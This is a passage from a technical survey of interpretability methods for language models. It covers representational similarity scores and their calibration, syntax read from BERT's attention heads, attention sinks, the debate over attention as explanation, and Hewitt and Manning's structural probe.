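For example, the tree for "the apple" is a noun phrase containing a determiner and a noun. It has six fragments: the two single-word pieces, and four versions of the phrase in which each word is either filled in or left blank. The tree for "the pear" also has six. The two trees share three fragments: the determiner "the", the phrase with both words blank, and the phrase with only "the" filled in. Their normalized similarity is 3 / √(6 × 6) = 0.5. Another parameter can reduce the weight of large fragments.

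Two of the three shared fragments contain the word "the", so the kernel measures shared vocabulary as well as structure. A model could score above zero just by recording which words a sentence contains. Chrupała and Alishahi therefore compared BERT with a bag-of-words representation, which ignores word order, and with randomly initialized models. BERT encoded substantially more syntax than these baselines, and the match was strongest in its intermediate layers.

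The method was first checked on networks that processed modulo-10 arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)−(3+7)). One network learned to compute the value, another to predict the depth of the expression's tree, and a third to rewrite the expression with its operators in front. The method behaved as expected on these expressions, whose structure and meaning were known exactly.

Plain RSA uses the correct trees only for scoring. As with SVCCA, a low score may just mean that the model also encodes many other things. Chrupała and Alishahi tried a variant that describes each sentence by its similarity to a set of reference sentences and fits a linear regression to predict the tree similarities from the neural ones. This variant can detect a property that the model encodes alongside many others, but like a probe, it fits parameters to annotated trees.

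### Bias from inputs, layers and neurons

CKA avoids the perfect correlations of CCA, but wide layers inflate its scores too. For two tables of independent random numbers, each with *n* inputs and *d* dimensions, the expected score is about *d* / (*n* + *d*). That is 0.02 for 100 dimensions and 5,000 inputs, 0.5 when *d* equals *n*, and 0.89 when *d* is eight times *n*. Real hidden states have most of their variance in a few directions, so their scores are usually less inflated than those of random numbers.

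Model depth creates another bias because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 chances for a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues found that the maximum CKA between unrelated synthetic models rose with the number of layers. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so both biases make them look more alike.

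Their correction compares the observed score *s* with scores from shuffled data. They shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its vector for one sentence lines up with the other model's vector for a different sentence, and recompute the score. They repeat this at least 200 times and find a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. A researcher who reports the best pair of layers must also take the best score across all pairs in each shuffle.

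Calibration removes chance similarity but leaves similarity that is real and trivial. Two models could pass the test just because both distinguish the same words. Saphra and Lopez's baseline of taggers trained on shuffled labels is stricter in this respect, since those taggers receive the same text as the language model.

Recording too few of a network's neurons causes the opposite error. Kang and colleagues showed that it makes both CCA and CKA underestimate similarity, because the principal directions of a small sample can differ greatly from those of the full network. In an image classifier, the CKA between a layer and a small sample of its own neurons was misleadingly low. To correct for this, they assume that the variances of the principal directions follow a power law, estimate how much sampling has distorted the directions, and infer the similarity of the full networks. The correction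 can reliably recover only the leading directions.

This problem mostly affects neuroscience, where nobody can record every neuron. Researchers can read every neuron in an open language model, so the usual danger there is using too few inputs.

### Recent comparisons of large models

In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) applied SVCCA to features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a set of features with only a few active at a time. They compared Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. SVCCA needs each row of one input to correspond to the same row of the other, so they first paired each feature in one model with a strongly correlated feature in the other.

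The similarity peaked at 0.73 in the middle layers and was about 0.35 in the early ones. Random pairings scored between 0.005 and 0.034, so the features clearly corresponded to some extent. But the random baseline did not include the search for the best partners. A stricter baseline would shuffle the inputs and then repeat the pairing, as Gröger and colleagues do when they search over layers. The choice of score also mattered, since RSA on the same features peaked at only 0.22.

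In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measured the similarity between models' representations and also tested whether one model's representations could replace another's. They first studied models from OpenAI, Google, Cohere and others that turn a text into a single vector. CKA scores between these models ranged from 0.595 to 0.881. They then trained a linear classifier on one model's vectors and fitted a linear map to convert a second model's vectors into the first model's space. On a sentiment task, a classifier trained on Google's vectors scored 94.5% on Google's vectors and 93.1% on converted OpenAI vectors. The largest drop in their main comparison was from 97.0% to 91.2%, on a question-classification task.

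Gorbett and Jana then tried to generate text by feeding converted hidden states from one chat model into the output head of another. Between Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, this worked only for states from the last one or two layers. On 100 multiple-choice questions, the final layers gave 70% accuracy in one direction and 58% in the other, while layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up gave 0%. They conclude that the models share an output space but not their internal reasoning. The 0% results are weak evidence that the internal reasoning differs, because an output head is trained on final states and may fail on middle ones even when the two models' middle layers are similar.

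Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found almost the reverse pattern. They gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models and divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct. Across the 14 models in the core group, CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this to mean that the models first represent the input in similar ways, then produce answers in different ways.

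Models were also more similar on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), although the opposite was true for mathematics. A probe trained to detect correct answers in one model was 66% accurate on others, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers. The probe therefore found little shared information, and that information seems to have had little effect on the models' answers.

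The high CKA scores need even more caution. Pairs of randomly initialized models scored 0.864, while trained pairs averaged 0.612, so a score of 0.875 doesn't prove that training made the models' representations similar. The group of hard problems had only 201 inputs, while the hidden states of one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, have 3,584 dimensions. Two matrices of independent random numbers with those dimensions would give a CKA of about 0.95. The inflation is probably much smaller for real hidden states, but the raw scores can't establish how much the models have in common. The drop after the decision point is harder to dismiss, since the number of inputs and the widths of the models stayed the same.

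The choice between SVCCA and CKA can also affect a study's conclusion. *Erased, but Not Gone* examines machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model, by comparing unlearned image classifiers with classifiers retrained without those data. Several methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. But on images of that class, the CKA between the resulting models and the retrained models was at most 0.63, while retrained models averaged 0.80 with one another. By that standard, unlearning had not made the models similar to ones that never saw the data.

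With SVCCA, the unlearned models looked closer to the retrained reference, largely because SVCCA gave two retrained models a lower similarity score in the final layers, so the unlearned models' scores were closer to that upper limit. Saphra and Lopez had found the same problem with language models, where two training runs reached a similarity of only about 0.64. A researcher who uses SVCCA to check whether a model has forgotten something needs to measure the similarity between retrained models too, or the forgetting may look more complete than it is.

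### Do capable models converge?

The calibration work was a response to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024). They proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when one model learns from text and another from images. Part of the evidence was that CKA between language and vision models rose with the language model's capability.

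Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on 1,024 pairs of images and texts, with 204 pairings of a language model and a vision model. The correlation between linear CKA scores and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. SVCCA scores also lost their upward trend in a smaller test with one family of vision models.

Mutual nearest neighbours, another kind of score, measures what fraction of the ten inputs closest to each input in one model are also among the ten closest in the other. Its correlation with capability barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. Chance has little effect on this score because its expected value for unrelated data is *k* / (*n* − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, however wide the models are.

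Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement. All 204 pairings of language and vision models were still more similar than chance, even by CKA, but the evidence that this overall similarity grows as models improve largely disappeared. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, give another reason not to equate similarity with quality. In their small, controlled networks, closer alignment did not necessarily come with better performance on new data.

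In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) dispute the emphasis on neighbours. They note that nearest-neighbour scores depend only on which inputs are related, while CKA also depends on how similar they are, so the comparison mixed this difference with the one between local and global scale. To separate the two, they built a minimum spanning tree for each model, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counted the links that two models' trees shared. This overlap also rose with capability after calibration, which they take as evidence of convergence at a global scale. The trend weakened when they also required the links' lengths to agree, and the same happened with nearest neighbours.

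The finding about distances is persuasive because it appeared with both kinds of link. The claim about global structure is less secure, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The new score also correlated at 0.968 with the nearest-neighbour score across the 204 pairings, so the two may measure much the same thing.

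## Reading syntax from attention weights

A similarity score describes a whole layer, so it can't show which words a model has linked to each other. Attention weights look better suited to this because every attention head assigns a weight to every pair of words, and a simple rule can turn those weights into a guess about the grammar. Using this rule, researchers have found heads in BERT that match particular grammatical relations very well, but no single head that parses whole sentences. The weights are also only part of what a head computes.

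### From weights to links

An attention head multiplies each token's representation by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight that token *i* gives token *j* depends on how well *i*'s query matches *j*'s key:

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l / √d)

Here *d* is the dimension of the query vector. The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens in the text, so each token's weights sum to 1. The head's output for token *i* is the weighted sum of the values, o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j.

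In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) read dependency links from these weights in BERT-base. BERT splits about 8% of the words in their data into pieces, so they first converted weights between tokens into weights between words. They summed the weights going to a word's pieces and averaged the weights coming from them. For example, if "small" gives 0.4 and 0.2 to the two pieces of a split noun, it gives the noun 0.6. A word's predicted governor is the other word it attends to most, ignoring the special tokens that BERT adds at the start and end of a text. They also tried every head in the opposite direction, with the governor attending to its dependent.

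This rule handles each word separately, so the links may not form a tree. The table shows invented weights for "Dogs chase small cats" and omits each word's weight on itself.

| Attending word | Dogs | chase | small | cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | – | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| chase | 0.5 | – | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| small | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | 0.8 |
| cats | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | – |

The rule correctly attaches "Dogs" to "chase" and "small" to "cats", but it attaches "cats" to "small" instead of to "chase". The UAS is therefore two out of three, and nothing connects the two halves of the sentence.

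A maximum spanning tree avoids this problem. Starting from a chosen root, the algorithm finds the tree that reaches every word and has the highest total weight. With "chase" as the root, the best tree links "chase" to "Dogs" (0.5), "chase" to "cats" (0.4) and "cats" to "small" (0.6), for a total of 1.5. Reaching "cats" through "small" instead, by linking "chase" to "small" (0.1) and "small" to "cats" (0.8), would lower the total to 1.4. The spanning tree recovers all three links.

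In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) applied both methods to BERT-large, which has 384 heads, and to RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text. They took the root of each spanning tree from the treebank, which gave the method a little help from the labels. They ignored the direction of links when scoring.

### Specialist heads

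No single attention head in BERT-base comes close to parsing English. On the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, the best of its 144 heads scored 34.5 UAS, compared with 26.3 for a baseline that attaches every word to the next word.

The results for individual relations were much better. Clark and colleagues found the best head for each relation and compared it with the best fixed position. For direct objects, as in "chased the cat", that position was two words to the left. One head attached direct objects to their verbs 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the fixed position. Another attached determiners to their nouns 94.3% of the time, compared with 51.7%. Htut and colleagues found similar results in BERT-large on a different treebank, and their comparison also included a BERT-large with random weights.

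| Relation | BERT-base, best head | Fixed position | BERT-large, best head | Fixed position | Random BERT-large, best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner (the → cat) | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Direct object (cat → chased) | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Subject (dog → chased) | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Adjective (small → cat) | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
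| Adverb (quickly → ran) | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 |

Specialist heads are most convincing where word order is a poor guide. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, reproduces an example from Clark and colleagues in which "its" attends sharply to "plant" across five intervening tokens. On noun compounds such as "guard dog", by contrast, the best head scored 70.4%, while choosing the next word scored 70.2%. A purely positional head could do that, and BERT has several. On average, five heads give more than half of their attention to the next token, and four give more than half to the previous one.

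It is unclear why some relations have better specialists than others. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) finds that probes do worse on relations whose governing words are more varied. It conjectures that attention heads have trouble connecting dependents to such varied words.

The accuracy figures for specialists are also easy to overinterpret. The 94.3% covers only determiners and ignores the same head's most-attended word for every verb and adverb. Parsing a new sentence with the specialists would first require knowing which words were determiners and which were objects, and this information comes from the treebank.

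The spanning trees gave no evidence that any single head captures a sentence's whole syntactic structure. Most of the trained models only slightly outperformed a right-branching tree, in which each word links to its neighbour, even with the correct root supplied. The direction of the links may partly explain this. In the trees that Htut and colleagues describe, each word is reached from a word that attends to it, so governors have to attend to their dependents. Clark and colleagues found that in nearly all their specialist heads, dependents attend to their governors instead. This is natural, since a word has only one governor but can have many dependents.

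The accuracy of specialist heads also doesn't seem to depend on how good the model is. RoBERTa outperforms BERT on many language tasks, but its best heads scored lower on most relations, including determiners (74.4%). Fine-tuning BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical made little difference. Fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another appeared to help with long-distance relations, raising accuracy on clausal subjects from 48.1% to 63.0%. However, all reported scores for that relation are multiples of 1/27. If the treebank has only 27 clausal subjects, the improvement is four examples.

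One head in BERT-base also does well on coreference, the task of finding which expressions refer to the same thing. Given a mention such as "she", it attended most to a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest mention was right 27% of the time, choosing the nearest one with the same main word 52%, and using a simple rule-based system 69%. Coreference links tend to be longer than grammatical ones, so a preference for nearby words is unlikely to explain this result.

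### Combining the heads

If syntax is spread over many specialists, a combination of heads should parse better than any one of them. Clark and colleagues tested this with a trained probe. It gives each head two weights, *w_k* for attention from a candidate governor *i* to the dependent *j* and *u_k* for attention in the opposite direction:

p(i | j) ∝ exp( Σ_k (w_k α_ij^k + u_k α_ji^k) )

The probe has 288 trained weights, two for each of the 144 heads, and it scored 61 UAS. A second version scored 77 UAS. Its weights depended on context-free vectors for the two words, so it could rely on the head that specializes in determiners when the words were "the" and "cat".

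The second version is a supervised parser, so it is open to the objection that a probe can learn the task from its labels. In one baseline, the same probe scored only 30 when it used attention from a BERT whose weights were random except for its word and position embeddings. In another, a small network that used word vectors and the distance between words, but no attention, scored 58. BERT's attention therefore improves parsing considerably, but a parser can achieve much of the probe's score of 77 without it.

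The simpler probe is arguably the better evidence, despite its lower score. It has access to word identity only through the attention weights, and 288 numbers leave little room for memorizing a vocabulary.

Clark and colleagues compare their probe's score of 77 with the structural probe's 80 UUAS, and suggest that BERT's vectors hold little more syntax than its attention weights. This inference is weak because, as they acknowledge, UUAS ignores the direction of links, and the structural probe uses one layer while theirs uses every attention head.

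### Looking for phrases

Attention might fit another description of sentence structure better than it fits dependency trees. Luo (2021), in *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?*, looked for constituency trees, which divide a sentence into nested phrases. Neighbouring words that spread their attention over the sentence in similar ways probably belong to the same phrase. The algorithm therefore measures how much the attention patterns of each pair of neighbours differ, splits the sentence where the difference is largest, and repeats the process within each part.

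The best head in BERT-base had an F1 score of 39.47, and a purely right-branching tree scored 39.46. F1 combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the method finds. Again, some heads specialized in particular types of phrase. The best head for noun phrases found 46.5% of them, while right-branching trees found 24.9%. For adverb phrases, the figures were 65.0% and 38.1%. On verb phrases and subordinate clauses, the best heads did slightly worse than right-branching trees.

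The near-tie in the overall score may be partly an artefact. English trees tend to branch to the right, so Luo, following earlier work, added a bonus to each distance:

d̂_i = d_i + 1.5 · mean(d) · (1 − (i − 1)/(m − 1))

Here *m* is the number of gaps. The bonus is one and a half times the average distance at the first gap and shrinks to zero at the last. If a head's distances are all about equal, the bonus alone produces a right-branching tree and a score of about 39.46. A head could therefore rank at the top while containing almost no information about phrases. The gains on noun and adverb phrases are harder to explain this way, because the baseline has the same bias and does much worse on them.

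### Choosing the best of many heads

All these scores for specialist heads are the best found in a search over many heads. As with searches over pairs of layers, this inflates the scores, especially when there are few examples. If 144 heads all had a true accuracy of 50% and made independent errors, the best head would score about 63% by luck on 100 examples of a relation, but only about 51% on 10,000.

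Direct objects and determiners are common, so luck can't explain gaps of more than 40 points. The random-weight model supports this, since the best of its 384 heads scored between 11% and 22% on every relation. But random heads are a weak baseline, because a trained model has heads that attend to fixed positions, and a search will find these whenever a relation favours a particular position. The best fixed position is therefore a more demanding baseline, and small gains over it, such as the five points for adverbs in BERT-large, are much less convincing than large ones. Choosing each head on one set of sentences and scoring it on another would remove the effect of luck.

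### Attention to the separator token

The parsing rule skips BERT's special tokens, but a large part of BERT's attention goes to them. One of these is the separator token, which marks the end of each text. Most of the passages that Clark and colleagues used had 128 tokens. If attention were spread evenly over such a passage, the two separators would receive about 1/64 of it, but in layers 6 to 10 they received more than half.

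Clark and colleagues proposed that attending to the separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. In the direct-object head, for example, objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. Another possible explanation is that the separator collects information about the whole passage, which other heads then read. Separators would then be expected to attend broadly to the rest of the text, but they gave over 90% of their attention to themselves and each other.

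They tested this idea with gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's word predictions. From layer 5 onward, the gradients for attention to the separator were very small, so slightly increasing or decreasing that attention would hardly have changed the predictions.

If a word gives 0.95 of its attention to the separator and at most 0.02 to any other word, the parsing rule still records the word with 0.02 as its governor. It treats this prediction just like one with a weight of 0.9, although the head may be effectively switched off in the first case.

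### Adding the value vectors

A head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore propose norm-based analysis. They write the output as a sum of terms α_ij f(x_j), where f(x_j) is token *j*'s value vector after the head's final linear transformation. They then measure each term's norm (length), ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖, which is small when f(x_j) is very short, even if the weight α_ij is large.

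Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, point out that vectors of similar length can also cancel each other, so direction matters too. Their measure is the share of the output that each token accounts for, in the direction of the output:

c_ij = ⟨o_i, α_ij f(x_j)⟩ / ‖o_i‖² = α_ij · (‖f(x_j)‖ / ‖o_i‖) · cos(o_i, f(x_j))

Here too, *o_i* is the output after the final transformation. Contribution weights sum to 1, but individual weights can be negative or greater than 1. The table shows an invented example in which "small" attends to three tokens and each vector has two entries.

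| Token | Attention weight | Vector f(x) | Weighted vector | Norm | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.6 | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, 0) | 0.60 | −1 |
| cat | 0.3 | (4, 1) | (1.2, 0.3) | 1.24 | 2 |
| the | 0.1 | (0, −3) | (0, −0.3) | 0.30 | 0 |

The weighted vectors add up to (0.6, 0). The separator has the largest attention weight, but the weighted vector from "cat" has about twice the norm of the separator's. The contribution weights also show that the separator reduces the output and that "the" has no effect in the output's direction, although it cancels the second entry of the vector from "cat".

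In BERT-base, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's weights and vector lengths largely cancelled out, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The separator, the other special token and punctuation all received large weights but contributed little, which supports the no-op account. For all other tokens the correlation was only −0.06. This is reassuring for attention-based parsing, which compares ordinary words with one another, but vector lengths still vary among those words, so they could change the ranking when two weights are close.

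Rarer words also tended to have vectors with larger norms (a rank correlation of 0.75), while word frequency had almost no relation to attention weight (0.06). A noun that attends strongly to a common word like "the" may therefore take in less from it than the weight suggests.

Kobayashi and colleagues' closest evidence on whether norms recover syntax better than weights comes from translation. In a German-to-English system, they matched each English word with a German word, either by attention weight or by norm, and compared the results with human alignments. The norms gave more accurate alignments. Earlier studies had described the alignments in Transformer attention as noisy, and some of that noise evidently came from using weights to measure them.

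Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested their measure on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They ranked tokens by attention weight, by two norm-based scores and by contribution weight, then set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero. The better a measure identifies important tokens, the more this should damage the model's predictions. In every model and at every removal rate, the damage was greatest when tokens were ranked by contribution weight and least when they were ranked by raw attention weight. When the lowest-ranked tokens were removed instead, ranking by contribution weight led to the least damage.

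In Llama 3.1 8B, attention weights explained 45% of the variance in contribution weights for tokens after the first, and 8% for the first token. This comparison is a less independent check than the removal test, because the attention weight is a factor in the contribution weight. These tests show that a large attention weight is an unreliable sign of influence, but none of them involved grammar, so a large weight could still be a good sign of a grammatical relation.

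### Attention sinks

Models other than BERT also give heavy attention to uninformative tokens, which researchers now call attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of them. In language models that process text from left to right, the sink is usually the first token, which every later token can attend to. In Llama and other widely used models, it can receive the largest weight in 98% of heads.

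A common explanation for the sink is that the attention formula makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant, so the excess weight has to go somewhere. In the no-op account, the sink's value vector is also short, so the excess has little effect on the head's output.

Two studies from 2026 complicate this account. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that in Llama 3.1 8B the first token's value vectors pointed slightly away from those of other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2. As they shrank these vectors towards zero in layers 2 to 30, the model's predictions got steadily worse. This should have made little difference if the sink only held unused attention. They conclude that the sink cancels the small contributions that build up from many weakly attended tokens.

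This doesn't necessarily conflict with the small gradients in BERT. Those gradients measure the effect of slightly changing one attention weight, while the newer experiment changed the value vector in nearly every layer at once. The models also differ.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, describe two kinds of attention sink that look identical in an attention map. In the first, the sink's value vector is close to zero and the head does nothing. In the second, the value vector has normal length and the head adds much the same information to every token. They trained small networks on tasks that required one kind or the other, then found both in large vision models. Setting the sink's value vector to zero in the vision models had little effect for the first kind and a clear effect for the second. These experiments did not test language models, but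 they are a good reason not to assume that every sink is a no-op.

Newer language models may have weaker attention sinks. According to Su and colleagues, Qwen3-Next uses gates that can reduce a head's output directly, and GPT-OSS has a learned bias that absorbs excess attention. Both mechanisms reduce the need for a head to put its unused attention on a token, so someone comparing raw attention weights between old and new models could mistake a change in architecture for a change in what the models have learned.

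### The dispute over attention as explanation

A separate debate concerns whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argue against treating the words with the largest weights as the reason for a prediction. They studied classifiers and question-answering systems, mostly built on recurrent networks. These systems encode each word in context, combine the resulting vectors in a single attention step and make a prediction.

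Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explained a model's predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients averaged about 0.44 with a recurrent encoder and about 0.67 with a simpler encoder that processed each word without its context. Importance scores from removing words one at a time also agreed only weakly with attention.

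They also argued that different attention weights should lead to a different prediction, but often they didn't. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste", but another set that emphasized "was" gave practically the same prediction. In many other cases, even shuffling the weights at random had little effect. Diabetes diagnosis from hospital records was a partial exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words were strong evidence.

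Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative weights, which Jain and Wallace had chosen separately for each text without checking whether any trained model would produce them. A review has about 179 tokens on average and the output is a single number, so, unsurprisingly, many sets of weights give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

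They proposed four tests:

- They replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On two news datasets this barely reduced performance (from 0.964 to 0.960 F1 on one of them), so those tasks couldn't settle the question: "attention is not explanation if you don't need it."
- They retrained the model from different random starting points to see how much its attention varied anyway. On the diabetes task, it varied a lot for negative cases.
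- They gave the learned weights to a simple network that processed each word without context. On the diabetes task, its F1 score was 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights.
- They trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while attending differently. This worked, although the weights could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's had. When they gave these new weights to the simple network, its score fell to 0.503 on diabetes and from 0.905 to 0.700 on film reviews. On a fourth task, diagnosing types of anaemia, the new weights worked as well as the originals.

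Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation. Attention can provide a plausible account of a prediction, but researchers should be cautious about treating it as the only faithful account of how the model got there. This seems right, and it concedes much to Jain and Wallace, who mainly disputed that attention provides faithful explanations.

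Serrano and Smith later found that multiplying attention by its gradient ranked words better than attention alone, as *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) recounts. In 2020, Bastings and Filippova asked why researchers should worry about the faithfulness of attention when other measures of importance already exist, according to *Order in the Court* (2021).

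Much of this dispute doesn't affect the search for syntax. Clark and colleagues replied to Jain and Wallace that they wanted to know what BERT had learned, not why it made a particular prediction. A head that reliably links objects to their verbs has that pattern even if other weights would have led to the same output, so the alternative weights don't matter when comparing the actual weights with a treebank. The third of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests resembles the probe that Clark and colleagues trained on attention weights, since both show whether the weights are useful to a simpler model.

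Other points do carry over. The gap between the two encoders in Jain and Wallace's first experiment suggests that attention becomes harder to interpret once the vectors contain context. By layer 8 of BERT, the vector at "cat" contains information from the rest of the sentence, so a head with a large weight from "small" to "cat" may be taking information that has little to do with the word "cat". Because training runs also vary, showing that BERT in general develops an object specialist would require testing several separately trained copies. A treebank score for one copy could reflect an accident of training.

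The most serious problem, which Millière raises about parameter-free methods in general, is that a head can match a grammatical relation without affecting the model's output. Boleda counts specialist heads among the evidence that language models process syntax in a nearly symbolic way, but defines such processing as requiring a small part of the network to be causally involved. Attention weights alone can't establish causal involvement. Clark and colleagues cite work by Michel and colleagues in which many of BERT's heads could be removed with little loss in performance.

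Luo removed attention heads according to how well they matched phrase structure. In a BERT fine-tuned to recognize duplicate questions, removing the seven worst of the 12 heads in each layer left accuracy above 80%. Removing the seven best left it more than 10 points lower. But in RoBERTa, removing up to six of the worst heads per layer did more harm than removing the same number of the best. Experiments that suppress syntactic attention during training are a more direct test.

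Researchers can also study a head through its effect on the output, without looking at its attention weights. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) studied translation in three multilingual models. It replaced the activity of single heads with activity from another input and measured whether the next word followed the other input's sentence structure. In Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse, one head in a middle layer seemed to account for most of the change in structure, while in mGPT several heads contributed. The heads also pushed the output somewhat towards the other input's language, so their effect was not purely syntactic.

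## Reading parse trees from distances between word vectors

No single attention head in BERT matches a sentence's whole dependency tree. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for whole trees in the word vectors instead. Their method, the structural probe, tests whether the distances between a layer's vectors match the distances between words in the tree. They found a close match in both ELMo and BERT. But the probe learns how to measure distance from annotated trees, so the match may come partly from the annotation.

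### From vectors to a tree

The tree distances between all pairs of words in a sentence determine its tree, except for the direction of the links. Two words share a link exactly when their distance is 1. "The dog chased the small cat" has 15 pairs of words, and the five pairs at distance 1 are the tree's links. If the distances between a network's word vectors equalled the tree distances, anyone could read the tree from the vectors.

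Hewitt and Manning hypothesize that there is a linear transformation, the same one for every sentence, after which the distances between word vectors match the distances between words in the parse tree. They did not expect the full vectors to match without it, because those have to encode much more than grammar. "Dog" and "cat", for example, might be close together because both are animals. The transformation can stretch the directions that matter for syntax and shrink or remove the others.

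Let h_i be the model's vector for word *i*, with *m* entries (768 in BERT-base). The transformation is a matrix B with *k* rows and *m* columns, and the squared distance between two words is

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j)) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

The entries of B are the probe's only parameters. Training adjusts them to make the squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances d_T in a treebank:

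min_B Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_i,j | d_T(w_i, w_j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)² |

The outer sum runs over sentences, and |s| is the number of words in a sentence. If the probe gives "The" and "small" a squared distance of 3.4 when their tree distance is 4, that pair adds an error of 0.6. Dividing by |s|² keeps long sentences from dominating the total, since they have far more pairs.

For a new sentence, Hewitt and Manning compute the minimum spanning tree of the predicted distances. These distances are not whole numbers, so one can't find the tree by picking out the pairs at distance 1. One way to build the minimum spanning tree is to link the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop.

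Fairly small errors in the predicted distances can change the tree. Suppose the probe predicts 0.9 for small–cat, 1.1 for the–small and 1.3 for the–cat. The algorithm adds the first two links and then skips a correct link, the–cat, because the three words are already connected. If the rest of the tree is right, the UUAS is 80%. But doubling every predicted distance would leave the tree unchanged, because only the order of the distances matters.

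### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning found that the probe consistently did better when they fitted squared distances, rather than plain distances, to the tree distances. They left the reason as an open question, though they suspected it might have to do with how the probe trains. The geometry of trees explains the result better.

We can place the root of the example sentence, "chased", at the origin and give each of the five links its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. Each word's position is then the sum of the link vectors on the path from the root to that word.

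| Word | Path from the root | Position | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| chased | – | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| dog | chased–dog | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| The | chased–dog–The | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| cat | chased–cat | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| the | chased–cat–the | (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| small | chased–cat–small | (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 |

Subtracting the position of "small" from that of "The" gives (1, 1, −1, 0, −1). Its squared length is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 4, which is the tree distance between the two words. The squared distance equals the tree distance for every pair of words, because the path between them takes one step of length 1 for each link and all the steps are perpendicular. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance is therefore the number of steps.

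Plain distance can't reproduce this tree in any number of dimensions. "Cat" has three neighbours, "chased", "the" and "small", and each would have to be at distance 1 from "cat" and at distance 2 from the other two. Two points that are both 1 away from "cat" and 2 away from each other must lie on exactly opposite sides of it. So "the" and "small" would both have to be opposite "chased", which would put them in the same place, at distance 0 instead of 2. With squared distances, the three neighbours only have to be at right angles to one another as seen from "cat", which is possible in a space with enough dimensions.

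*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) proves that any tree with *n* nodes can be placed in *n* − 1 dimensions so that the squared distance between any two nodes exactly equals the number of edges between them. The paper constructs this arrangement, which it calls a Pythagorean embedding, in the same way as in the table. With plain distances, the only trees that fit exactly are chains, in which no node has more than two neighbours.

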